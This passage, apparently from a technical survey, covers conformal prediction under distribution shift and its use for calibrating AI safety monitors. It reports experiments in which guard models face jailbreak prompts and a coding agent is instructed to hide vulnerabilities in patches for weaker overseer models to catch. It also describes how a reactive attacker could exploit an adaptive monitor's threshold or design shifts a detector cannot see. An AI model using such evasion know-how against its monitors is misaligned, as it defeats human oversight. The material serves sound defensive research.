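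The weight of an input *x* is its density ratio *w*(*x*), which is how many times as common *x* is in deployment as in the calibration data. The threshold for a new case *x* is the smallest score *q* for which

$$\sum_{i:\,S_i\le q} w(X_i) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(X_i)+w(x)\Bigr).$$

If no *q* is large enough, the threshold is infinite and the method returns every answer.

Suppose the calibration scores are 1 to 9 and the target is 80%. Without weights, *k* is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the threshold is 8. Then suppose inputs like those behind the scores 7, 8 and 9 become three times as common relative to the rest. Those three scores get a weight of 3, while the other six and the new case keep a weight of 1. The total weight is 6 + 9 + 1 = 16, and 80% of that is 12.8. The scores up to 8 have a combined weight of only 12, while the scores up to 9 have 15, so the threshold rises to 9.

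If the new case's own weight is above 3.75, the nine known scores carry less than 80% of the total weight, and the method returns every possible answer. This is reasonable, since a high weight means the calibration set contains few inputs like the new one.

The proof adapts the rank argument. Suppose someone sees all *n* + 1 cases but doesn't know which one is new. Under exchangeability, each is equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, the probability of an arrangement is the product of all the cases' calibration probabilities times the density ratio of the case in the new position. The chance that a particular case is the new one is therefore proportional to its weight. The new score then falls at or below the weighted threshold with probability at least 1 − α.

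Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 noise measurements from NASA aerofoils, with a coverage target of 90%. Without a shift, ordinary conformal prediction covered an average of 90.2% of test cases over 5,000 random splits. When they resampled the test cases to favour certain inputs, coverage fell to 82.2%. Weighting by the true density ratios, which they knew because they had created the shift, raised it to 90.8%.

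Coverage varied more between splits with weighting than it had without a shift, because a few heavily weighted examples largely determine the threshold. A common measure of this is the effective sample size:

$$\hat n = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i w(X_i)\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w(X_i)^2}$$

In the example with nine scores, the effective sample size is 15²/33, or about 6.8. As in ordinary conformal prediction, the guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows that aiming for a higher coverage level can give a high-probability guarantee for the one set an operator has. The increase needed can be large when a rare group becomes common. If a group's density ratio is 21, a bound that scales with the largest ratio is as loose as if the calibration set were 1/21 of its actual size.

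Weighting cannot correct for inputs that never occur in the calibration distribution, because their density ratio is infinite. The operator also has to estimate the ratios, commonly by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from deployment inputs. If the classifier gives an input a probability *p* of coming from deployment, the odds *p*/(1 − *p*) are proportional to the density ratio, and the constant factor cancels out. This method needs many deployment inputs but no labels for them. Errors in the estimated ratios weaken the coverage guarantee.

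### When the estimated weights collapse

Density-ratio estimates can fail completely for safety classifiers. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tried density-ratio weighting on two small classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two larger guard models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. The calibration set had 300 harmless prompts, and the target coverage was 90%. Leong estimated the ratios from each model's internal activations and restricted them to between 0.1 and 10.

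The table shows coverage when the input changed to harmful prompts that GPT-4o had paraphrased.

| Classifier | Before the shift | After, without weights | After, with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91.0% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88.0% | 36.5% | 37.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89.0% | 17.5% | 19.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19.0% | 19.5% |

Weighting failed for every model except DeBERTa. The activations have 768 to 4,096 dimensions, and with so few examples a classifier could perfectly separate the calibration prompts from the deployment prompts. It therefore gave every calibration prompt almost no chance of appearing in deployment. All 300 got the minimum weight of 0.1, and because the weights were equal, they left the calibration scores unchanged. The effective sample size was 300 out of 300, which would normally be a good sign, so an operator who checked only that figure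 would have missed the failure.

Too many dimensions can cause this even without a shift. When Leong randomly split harmless prompts into two groups, a classifier using Text-Moderation's activations told the groups apart with 94% accuracy on the prompts it was trained on, but did no better than chance on new ones. Almost a third of the calibration prompts still got the minimum weight.

On another shift, to jailbreak prompts from public collections, compressing the activations to 32 dimensions stopped the weights from collapsing for both guard models. Coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 64 dimensions, the weights for ShieldGemma collapsed again, and with 128 they collapsed for both models. Leong didn't test whether compression restores coverage on the other kinds of shift.

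These gains are weak evidence that weighting makes a safety classifier more useful. Every calibration prompt was harmless and every prompt after the shift was harmful, so this wasn't a pure covariate shift and the theorem doesn't apply. Leong also didn't measure the size of the prediction sets, so coverage could have risen just because more sets contained both "safe" and "unsafe". An operator who mainly wants to catch harmful prompts would do better to calibrate on harmful examples.

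### Guarding against every nearby distribution

An operator who can't estimate a shift may still assume a limit on its size. Distributionally robust conformal prediction sets a threshold that maintains the target coverage for every distribution within a chosen distance of the calibration distribution.

Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, use a distance with two parts. Every score may move by up to η, and a share ρ of cases may change in any way at all. The first part covers small disturbances such as sensor noise (and small changes that an adversary makes to individual inputs), while the second covers new kinds of cases. The worst-case threshold has a simple formula:

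$$\hat q_{\text{robust}} = \text{Quantile}_{\,1-\alpha+\rho}(S_1,\dots,S_n)+\eta$$

With α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, the operator takes the 95th percentile of the calibration scores instead of the 90th and adds η. The exact method also includes a small correction for sample size. When η is zero, the resulting threshold protects against every distribution within total variation distance ρ of the calibration distribution.

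If ρ is α or more, no finite threshold can guarantee the error limit, because the changed cases alone could account for all the permitted errors. This is a serious problem for strict safety limits. For example, an operator who wants to miss at most 1% of dangers, and thinks 1% of future dangers could be entirely new, has to flag everything.

An older version measures distance by χ² divergence, which is the average squared difference between the density ratio and 1 over the calibration distribution. A limit of *D* = 0.1 would allow half of all cases to become 32% more common and the other half 32% rarer. If a monitor misses a share *p* of unsafe cases before the shift, its worst possible miss rate afterwards is

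$$p+\sqrt{D\,p(1-p)}.$$

The monitor must start with a miss rate of about 3.9% to stay below 10% with *D* = 0.1. It must start at about 0.084% to stay below 1%, which takes roughly 1,200 unsafe calibration examples instead of 99. The χ² version can support strict limits because it excludes any case that the calibration distribution could never produce, but some of the most worrying shifts for a safety monitor involve such cases.

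Aolaritei and colleagues compared ordinary conformal prediction with two robust versions, Lévy–Prokhorov and χ², on images with added noise and some wrong labels. Ordinary conformal prediction lost more coverage as the disturbance grew, while both robust versions stayed above 90%. The robust versions produced prediction sets of similar size on ImageNet photographs, but on handwritten digits the Lévy–Prokhorov sets were much smaller. Coverage was very sensitive to the χ² limit, so the researchers had to tune that limit separately for each disturbance.

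The Lévy–Prokhorov method was also tested on wildlife photographs from cameras in new locations. At the settings of η and ρ that just reached 90% coverage, the average set contained about 7 of 182 possible species labels. This is close to a best case, because finding those settings required labelled photographs from the new locations. An operator without such labels would have to guess them. Guessing too low leaves coverage below target, while guessing too high makes the sets larger than necessary. For a safety monitor that limits misses, the equivalent of larger sets is more false alarms.

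### Testing for a shift

Another option is to keep the ordinary threshold and watch for signs that it no longer applies. Leong's shift detector does this without labels by comparing the latest 100 or 200 danger scores with a fixed reference sample. It raises an alarm when the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, exceeds a limit set on harmless traffic.

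Leong ran the detector 800 times on streams that switched from harmless prompts to one of five kinds of shifted text, most of it harmful. The detector raised an alarm in every run. In 87% of runs, the alarm came after the switch and the detector raised no alarm on a matching stream without a switch. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 prompts.

This was an easy test, because almost the whole stream changed at once. In simulations of partial shifts, at least 20% of the prompts had to change for the detector to catch the shift in 80% of streams. The detector also raised false alarms when harmless traffic became more varied. For DeBERTa, the false-alarm rate was 4.3% on the original kind of traffic and 23.4% on a mixture that included computer code and creative writing. An operator would have to set the detector's threshold using traffic as varied as that in deployment.

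False alarms add up over many windows, as they do over the steps of a trajectory. A conformal test martingale avoids this by limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

It starts from conformal p-values, which measure how unusual each new case is compared with earlier ones. If the cases are exchangeable and ties are broken at random, these p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on each p-value before seeing it. A simple bet multiplies the gambler's money by

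$$1+s\,(p-0.5),$$

where *s* is −1 for a bet on small p-values, 1 for a bet on large ones, and 0 for no bet. Under exchangeability, the average multiplier is exactly 1. As with the bets in e-CRC, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches *c* units is then at most 1/*c* (a result called Ville's inequality), so an alarm at 100 units limits the chance of ever having a false alarm to 1%.

Suppose a shift makes new cases so unusual that their p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2. A gambler who bets on small p-values then multiplies their money by about 1.4 per case, so one unit becomes 100 after about 14 cases. The same bet loses about 4% per case when there is no shift, so a gambler who started long before the shift would have little left when it arrived. Practical versions therefore divide the money among several bets and keep moving some of it between them.

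Computing these p-values usually requires the correct answers, which may arrive late or not at all. The operator can instead score the inputs alone, for example by their distance from the nearest earlier input, but that test can't detect a change in the correct answers.

### Ignoring harmless shifts

An ordinary conformal test martingale can raise an alarm for a harmless shift. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. If a hospital starts to see more young adults, whose risk is low and easy to predict, the model may work as well as before. If the hospital sees patients much older than those in the training data, or a new microbe makes the disease worse in children, the staff need a warning.

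WATCH runs two martingales. One uses only the inputs, and when it passes a set threshold, WATCH starts estimating density ratios and reweighting the calibration scores. The main martingale then uses the weighted p-values to test whether the weights fully account for the shift, so it should stay low if the inputs have changed mildly and the estimated ratios are accurate. An alarm from the main martingale suggests that the correct answers have changed or that the inputs have changed too much for reweighting to work. If the input martingale has stayed low, the likely cause is a change in the answers. If both have risen, WATCH attributes the alarm to an extreme change in inputs, although the answers could have changed too.

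On three tabular datasets with harmless shifts, ordinary martingales raised unnecessary alarms every time. WATCH raised none on average, and it kept coverage on target with narrower prediction intervals. On mildly corrupted images, WATCH raised roughly a third as many unnecessary alarms but missed slightly more necessary ones.

When Prinster and colleagues changed the relationship between inputs and answers, WATCH raised an alarm after an average of 121 to 183 cases, depending on the dataset. A method that tracks prediction errors directly, with the same 1% limit on false alarms, took 514 to 985 cases. Ordinary martingales, which bet on p-values without WATCH's weighting, were about as fast as WATCH, so the speed comes from the betting. The weighting mainly prevents unnecessary alarms.

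The limit on false alarms assumes that the estimated density ratios are correct. Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on tabular data and small images, and Leong's results suggest that accurate ratios would be harder to estimate from a guard model's activations. Computing the main martingale also requires the true answer for each case.

### Shifts that the p-values don't show

A martingale can fail to detect even a very large shift, because the p-values, which are uniform under exchangeability, can stay uniform when the data are no longer exchangeable. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) constructs a case in which the shift has no effect on the p-values.

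In this example, *x* and *y* are both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The score is the true probability density of *y* given *x*, which would be the ideal score for making predictions. It depends only on how far *y* is from its expected value, *x*/2. The mean of *x* then jumps from 0 to 20 and the mean of *y* from 0 to 10. The old and new data form two separate clusters, but *y* − *x*/2 has the same distribution as before, so the scores do too, and the p-values remain uniform.

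In a simulation with 10,000 cases before the change and 10,000 after it, the martingale did not grow. When Hallberg Szabadváry instead moved both means to 2, a much smaller change, the distribution of *y* − *x*/2 shifted and the martingale grew to more than 10²⁵⁵.

The martingale's failure to detect the change did not harm the predictions in this example. Coverage stayed on target and the intervals were no wider, because the change didn't affect the relationship between *x* and *y*. A martingale of this kind detects shifts that alter the scores, which are also the shifts that can alter marginal coverage.

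Marginal coverage can hold even when a shift makes a safety monitor less effective. If a guard model's scores fall for weapons requests and rise for insults, and the changes cancel out in the overall distribution, the p-values remain uniform while the monitor misses more weapons requests. An adversary who knows the score might also be able to design a shift that leaves the p-values uniform. Hallberg Szabadváry leaves open how often such a shift is possible with realistic models.

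Adding a second score that responds to the inputs themselves, such as Mahalanobis distance, would detect the jump in this example. But running a separate test for each score makes each test less sensitive, because two martingales would each have to reach 200 units instead of 100 to keep the total chance of a false alarm at 1%. A score that responds to any unfamiliar input also responds to harmless ones, such as the Swahili conversations in the tests by Feng and colleagues.

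### Using a few labels from deployment

*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) makes no assumption about how the data have changed, but its method requires a small labelled sample from deployment. The shift in the title is between the model's old training data and its current use, so the calibration examples and new cases remain exchangeable. Ordinary conformal prediction calibrated on this sample would also reach its target.

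The method improves coverage on cases where the old model has become unreliable. It uses part of the labelled sample to train an audit model, which predicts whether the old model's answer is correct. One version uses this prediction to adjust the old model's probabilities, then calibrates them on the rest of the sample. Another groups cases by the old model's predicted reliability and sets a threshold for each group.

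Zhou and colleagues tested the method on a model trained to recognise tumours in tissue images from one hospital. In deployment, 10% of the images came from another hospital. With 200 to 2,000 labelled images, every method reached 90% coverage overall, but ordinary conformal prediction fell well below 90% on the images where the old model was least reliable. The audited versions had higher coverage on those images, with prediction sets of about the same average size.

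The guarantee holds only while new cases resemble the labelled sample. If the data keep changing, the operator needs a continuing supply of new labels to update the threshold.

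## Can labels gathered during deployment keep the error rate on target?

A conformal threshold normally stays fixed after calibration, and reweighting corrects only for shifts that the operator can estimate. If the correct label arrives soon after each case, the operator can instead adjust the threshold after each one, making the monitor more cautious after an error and slightly less cautious after a success. Over a long run, this keeps the average error rate close to the target however the data change, but it doesn't control when the errors occur.

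### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replaced the fixed error rate α with a working value α*ₜ* that changes after each case. At step *t* the method computes the conformal threshold for an error rate of α*ₜ*, returns the prediction set, and then receives the true answer. Let err*ₜ* be 1 if the set left out the true answer and 0 if it didn't. The update is

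$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, an error lowers α*ₜ* by 0.009, which makes the next sets larger, and a correct set raises it by 0.001. These changes cancel out when there is one error for every nine correct sets, which is the target rate.

To get the long-run guarantee, add up the updates over *T* steps and rearrange:

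$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}.$$

The right-hand side shrinks as *T* grows, because α*ₜ* can't move far. If it falls below 0, the method returns every possible answer, so it can't make an error and α*ₜ* rises again. If it climbs above 1, the method returns an empty set, which is always an error, and α*ₜ* falls. No step is larger than γ, so α*ₜ* stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and therefore

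$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

With γ = 0.01 and an initial α₁ = 0.1, the average error rate is within 0.091 of the target after 1,000 steps and within 0.0091 after 10,000. Most of that margin allows for too few errors. The number of errors can exceed the target number by at most (α₁ + γ)/γ = 11, so there are at most 111 errors in the first 1,000 cases and 1,011 in the first 10,000.

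The proof uses only arithmetic, so it holds for a bad model, any distribution shift, and data an adversary picks. However, an operator who wants to limit the miss rate must update only after unsafe cases, so *T* counts only those cases. If one prompt in 10,000 is unsafe, 1,000 updates take about ten million prompts.

A larger γ makes the method react faster to a shift but makes the size of its sets less stable. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 to predict stock-market volatility with a coverage target of 90%. They examined 12 stocks and highlighted four for which a fixed error rate had clearly failed. With the fixed rate, coverage over two-year windows strayed far from 90%, for example for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage varied no more than it would if each day had an independent 10% chance of an error.

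### Errors can cluster

Suppose the data shift so badly that every set that omits any answer also omits the true one. If γ = 0.01 and α*ₜ* starts at 0.1, the method makes 12 errors in a row before α*ₜ* falls below zero. It then returns every possible answer for nine cases, makes an error on the tenth, and repeats this cycle. The error rate settles at exactly 10%, although none of the sets is useful.

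A method can meet the coverage target without using the data. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes a baseline called the "Trivial Predictor". For a 90% target, it returns nine sets containing every possible outcome and then one empty set. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) gives a similar example. As *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) points out, long-run coverage ensures neither reliable coverage at any particular time nor informative sets.

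One way to rule out such tricks is to require the target coverage separately for each threshold, among the cases where the method used it. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) studies this requirement, called threshold-calibrated coverage. The trivial predictor fails it, because its full sets have 100% coverage and its empty sets have none. The paper also extends adaptive conformal inference to overlapping groups, with one adjustable term for each group. Its limit on a group's coverage error is proportional to √*T* divided by the number of cases in the group, so the guarantee is much weaker for rare groups.

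Even on stable data, a constant step size makes coverage swing indefinitely. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) proved this in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* for a common variant that adjusts the threshold itself instead of α*ₜ*. When cases are drawn independently from one distribution and the model never changes, the coverage of the next set falls to 0% and rises to 100% infinitely often.

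They shrink the steps over time, for example in proportion to *t*^(−0.6). The threshold then converges to the right value on stable data, and the long-run guarantee still holds for any data, although it is looser. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the step size is exactly *t*^(−0.6), average coverage after *T* cases is within 2/*T*^0.4 of the target, or 5 percentage points after 10,000 cases. By then each step is 0.4% of its original size, so the method reacts slowly to a late shift. An operator who suspects a shift can reset the steps to a larger size, and the long-run guarantee still holds if resets are rare enough.

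Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) showed in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that part of this conflict is unavoidable. A method with exactly a 10% chance of error on every case makes 1,000 errors in 10,000 cases on average, with a standard deviation of 30. Adaptive conformal inference with γ = 0.01 never exceeds the target by more than 11 errors. To stay within that limit, it has to compensate for ordinary bad luck by making its sets larger than necessary. Gui and colleagues proved that if the permitted deviation from the target shrinks no faster than 1/√*T*, a method can stay within it on every sequence and still do about as well as split conformal prediction on stable data. Any tighter limit makes coverage at individual steps worse. Their method uses split conformal prediction and overrides it only when it would otherwise break the long-run limit.

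### A car monitor that gets its labels for free

Labels require no extra work when the monitor predicts something that the system will soon measure. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, built such a monitor for simulated racing cars. At each step, a neural network uses the car's last five states to predict the next five. The monitor computes the predicted safety margin, which is the smallest distance to an obstacle along that path minus a required clearance. Five steps later, it can compute the real margin. The nonconformity score is the amount by which the predicted margin exceeded the real one. Adaptive conformal prediction turns past scores into a safety allowance, and the monitor raises an alarm when the predicted margin is smaller than the allowance.

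After a shift, poor predictions make the allowance large and cause false alarms. Lin and colleagues therefore added incremental learning. The monitor saves the paths it predicted badly. The researchers then group similar paths and fine-tune a new predictor for each group. During a drive, the monitor selects the predictor whose training paths best match the current path. The original predictor stays available, so the system keeps what it learned about familiar conditions.

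In the first study, a small car drove through a square of hallways, guided by 21 laser distance readings. The researchers created shifts by removing some readings or adding noise. In the second, a car trained with one other vehicle on the track encountered up to five others. The table gives recall (the share of violations of the required clearance that the monitor flagged), followed by precision (the share of alarms that were real).

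| Method | Five readings missing | Noisy readings | Five other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction without an allowance | 48% / 100% | 79% / 97% | 82% / 71% |
| Ordinary conformal | 56% / 85% | 90% / 79% | 90% / 67% |
| Robust conformal | 45% / 87% | 63% / 87% | 77% / 71% |
| Adaptive conformal | 56% / 92% | 96% / 61% | 97% / 54% |
| Adaptive conformal with incremental learning | 94% / 76% | 98% / 79% | 98% / 59% |

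With missing readings, adaptive conformal prediction alone caught no more violations than the ordinary version, so the large gain came from retraining the predictor. In the other two settings, the adaptive version raised recall but caused many more false alarms, and retraining recovered some of the lost precision. The full system's alarms came an average of 4.8 to 4.9 steps, out of a possible five, before a violation. The robust version had no valid guarantee in these tests because the shifts were larger than it allows.

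The adaptive guarantee applies to the predicted margins, with a long-run coverage target of 90%. It doesn't directly limit the share of collisions that the monitor misses, and it is loose over short periods. With the study's γ of 0.005, it guarantees average coverage of only about 80% over 200 steps, the longest run in the hallway study. The monitor also received error-free data on the car's state and every obstacle, even when the car's controller received corrupted readings. A real monitor would have to rely on sensors that could fail in the same way.

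### When most cases never get a label

A chat service has no such automatic labels. If its staff review only the prompts that the monitor flags, they learn only about the unsafe prompts it caught. An operator who ran adaptive conformal inference on those labels would record no errors, so α*ₜ* would rise after every update. With the earlier settings, 900 confirmed catches would raise it from 0.1 to 1, and the monitor would stop flagging anything.

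Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* by choosing at random which cases to label. For each case, their method, Online Conformal Prediction with Queries, either returns a prediction set or obtains the correct label, but never both, so the sets it returns are never checked. The method suits a system in which a monitor that uses little compute handles most prompts and passes the rest to a person or a stronger model.

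The method chooses among a finite list *M* of thresholds between 0 and 1. A threshold *m* gives the set of all answers whose probability is within *m* of the highest. At *m* = 0 the set normally contains one answer, and at *m* = 1 it contains all of them. For each case, each threshold has a hypothetical reward *R*, which is 0 if its set would leave out the true answer and 1 − *m*(1 − β) otherwise. The reward favours small sets that contain the true answer, and the operator sets β between 0 and 1 to control how much coverage matters.

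1. With probability ε, query the label. Compute the reward each threshold would have earned, and add 1 − (1 − *R*)/ε to that threshold's running total.
2. Otherwise, add 1 to every total and pick a threshold at random, with probabilities that grow exponentially with the totals as they stood before this case.

On average, a threshold's total grows by (1 − ε) + ε − (1 − *R*) = *R* per case. So the totals are unbiased estimates of the rewards, even though the method computes actual rewards only when it queries.

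The coverage guarantee follows from comparing the method with the best single threshold. A threshold of 1 always earns β, so the best one earns at least β*T* in total. If the method earns at most *N* less than the best threshold, it earns at least β*T* − *N*. It earns at most 1 per case, and only when it returns a set containing the truth, so at least β*T* − *N* of the cases have correct sets. Skalse and colleagues proved a limit on *N* for which a query share of *T*^(−1/3) gives

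$$E[\text{coverage}] \ge \beta - \frac{2\sqrt{\ln |M|}+1}{T^{1/3}}.$$

Each query counts as an error here, so coverage among the sets actually returned is higher.

At *T* = 8,000, the query share is 5%, or about 400 labels. But with 32 thresholds, the last term is 24 percentage points, so no value of β can guarantee 90% coverage. At a million cases, the query share falls to 1%, or 10,000 labels, and the last term to about 5 points. Skalse and colleagues showed that no method can make *N* grow more slowly than *T*^(2/3) in this setting, unless β is 1 and returning every answer is already optimal.

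They tested the method on WildGuardMix, a collection of safety prompts. They trained a small classifier, using only ordinary prompts, to label each prompt as safe or as one of 13 kinds of risk. Its accuracy was 78.5% on 8,584 ordinary prompts and 59.1% on 6,404 adversarial rewrites.

With β = 0.75 and 64 thresholds, the query method covered 72.1% of the adversarial prompts with an average set of three labels out of 14. The formula guarantees only about 48% coverage in that case. Adaptive conformal inference gave modestly smaller sets at the same coverage, but it received every label, while the query method requested about 5% of them. These results are for prediction sets and don't give a miss rate.

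### Attackers who react to the monitor

The query method's guarantee assumes an oblivious adversary, who fixes the whole sequence of prompts in advance. This adversary may know the classifier, the algorithm and β, but can't change later prompts in response to how the monitor handles earlier ones. Real attackers often can, for example by noticing which prompts the service blocks, inferring that its threshold is currently lax, and sending their most dangerous requests then.

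The proof compares the method with the best single threshold on the same prompts. If the prompts are fixed, that threshold's result is what the operator would have got by using it throughout. This no longer holds with a reactive attacker, who would have sent different prompts against a different threshold. Skalse and colleagues leave reactive attackers to future work.

Adaptive conformal inference keeps its long-run guarantee even against an attacker who reacts to the monitor, but the attacker can choose when the errors happen. Suppose a monitor has a 10% limit on the miss rate and γ = 0.01, and its operator learns the true label of every attack. The attacker first sends 900 blatant attacks that score above every calibration example. The monitor catches them all, and αₜ rises from 0.1 to 1. The attacker then switches to subtle attacks that score below every calibration example, and the monitor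 misses 112 in a row. The overall miss rate is 11.1%, which is above the 10% limit but still within the long-run guarantee.

### Controlling the harm from actions

A prediction error matters only if it leads to a bad action. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, apply the same kind of update directly to a system's behaviour. Let λ*ₜ* measure how cautiously the system acts, and let ℓ*ₜ* be the loss from its latest action, between 0 and 1. After each action,

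$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta\,(\ell_t-\varepsilon),$$

where η is the step size and ε is the target for the average loss.

Returning every answer always prevents a prediction error, but there may be no action that prevents harm at once. The theory therefore requires the system to be "eventually safe". There must be a level of caution λ_safe such that, if the system stays at or above it for *K* steps, its average loss over those steps is no higher than the target. A robot may need several steps to get out of someone's way, for example. If the system starts no more than one step above λ_safe, the average loss after *t* ≥ *K* steps is at most

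$$\varepsilon+\frac{(\lambda_{\text{safe}}-\lambda_1)/\eta+K}{t}.$$

The proof sums the updates, as before. It assumes nothing about the data, but someone has to know that a safe level of caution exists.

Lekeufack and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a crowded area where pedestrians followed paths recorded on video. The controller adjusted how strongly the robot avoided people, to keep its average distance from the nearest person at 2 metres or more. At the three highest step sizes, the robot crossed in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision. With adaptive conformal inference, it took 25 to 27 seconds and hit someone at every step size they tried. A wrong prediction about a distant pedestrian could enlarge the prediction sets until the robot had nowhere to go, and people sometimes walked into it while it stood still.

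This was a single scene, and it also shows that a high average distance does not rule out a collision. At the lowest step size, the new controller averaged 3.3 metres, well above its target, but still collided with a pedestrian.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) uses this theory to set the weight λ*ₜ* given to an AI agent's overseers, which are weaker models. The agent proposes several actions and gives each a usefulness score *U*. The overseers score the same actions, and the penalty Δ for an action is the total difference between their scores for it and their scores for a safe default. The system takes the action with the highest *U* − λ*ₜ*Δ. If λ*ₜ* is high enough, it always takes the default, which by assumption causes no loss.

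They tested this on 300 software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each problem, each with a different amount of effort. For the most thorough patch, the agent had a 50% chance of being told to insert a hidden vulnerability. The least thorough patch was the safe default. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, reviewed each patch in ten calls, and each call included only four random files for context.

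For comparison, the last column below gives the calculated share of problems that a random choice between the most and least thorough patches would solve at the same rate of vulnerable patches.

| Target for vulnerable patches | Actual rate | Problems solved | Solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
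| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The actual rates are close to the targets, but this is little evidence that the overseers' scores are useful, because the update would push the rate towards the target even if those scores were noise. The overseers' contribution is the difference between the last two columns, which is at most 1.2 points, or about four problems out of 300. The automatic adjustment was more clearly useful when the share of sabotaged patches jumped from 20% to 80% partway through. The rate stayed within about 2 points of the target, while the rate under an adaptive majority vote among the overseers rose far above it.

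In the experiment, the controller received the correct label for the patch, vulnerable or not, after every choice. In deployment, an operator would have to find out whether the patch was vulnerable, perhaps months later. Overman and Bayati proved that a delay of up to *D* steps adds only *D*/(*t* + 1) to the upper limit on the average loss, and that random labelling errors that average to zero do little harm. Reviewers who consistently miss the same vulnerabilities remain a problem, as they are for a fixed threshold.

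Overman and Bayati also warn that the method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes. The controller lowers its level of caution a little after every safe step until something goes wrong.

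## How is a confidence bound trained against an adversary?

Conformal prediction adjusts a threshold without changing the model, whereas adversarial training changes the model itself. It searches for inputs on which the model's confidence is most wrong, then trains the model further to correct its confidence on those inputs. There is no standard algorithm for training a confidence bound this way. Researchers developed a family of methods, mainly for image classifiers between 2018 and 2022.

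### Search and repair

Ordinary adversarial training aims at correct answers, not correct confidence. For a network *f* with weights *w*, an input *x*, its label *y* and a training loss *L*, the objective is

$$\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\bigl(f(x+\delta;w),\,y\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here δ is a change to the input, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the defence assumes an adversary can make. In this version each pixel may change by up to ε. The inner maximum is a search for the most damaging permitted change, and the outer minimum is the usual training. Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a large network, so the standard search takes small steps, each in a direction that raises the loss, and moves the input back within the budget whenever it goes over.

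The same form can train a monitor's upper bound on risk. Let *r*(*x*) be the true risk of a case and *u*(*x*) the monitor's bound. An illustrative objective is

$$\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,u(x)+\lambda\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\bigl(r(x+\delta)-u(x+\delta)\bigr)_+\Bigr],$$

where Δ is the set of permitted changes and the subscript + means that negative values count as zero. The first term keeps the bound tight. The second penalises the largest amount by which the true risk exceeds the bound, and λ sets the balance between them.

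Suppose a monitor can't tell 100 prompts apart. One of them has a permitted rewrite with a risk of 1, while the other 99 have a risk of 0 however an attacker rewrites them. The monitor gives all 100 the same bound *u*, so the average objective is *u* + λ(1 − *u*)/100. If λ is below 100, the best choice is *u* = 0, which is tight but false for the dangerous prompt. If λ is above 100, the best choice is *u* = 1, which is never false but flags all 100 prompts. Changing λ can't solve this problem, so the monitor needs a model that can distinguish the dangerous prompt from the rest.

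In practice the true risk is rarely known. Most methods in this family instead limit the network's confidence, meaning the highest probability it gives to any answer, on inputs where it has no good basis for an answer. An operator can then send low-confidence cases to a person. (A different approach searches over hypotheses about the world instead of changes to the input.)

### Low confidence around atypical inputs

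Hein and colleagues, who proved that ReLU networks become overconfident far from their training data, proposed a remedy in the same 2018 paper. Their method, Adversarial Confidence Enhanced Training (ACET), adds a second term to the ordinary training loss:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\bigl(f(x_i),y_i\bigr)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_Z\Bigl[\max_{\|z-Z\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\log\,\text{confidence}(z)\Bigr]$$

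*Z* is a random noise image. To make these images, the researchers either shuffled the pixels of training images or drew pixels at random, and then blurred the result. Noise made up half of each training batch. For each noise image, the researchers ran a 40-step search for a nearby image on which the network was as confident as possible, then trained the network to be less confident on that image. When they skipped the search and lowered confidence only on the noise images themselves, the networks remained highly confident on images close to the noise.

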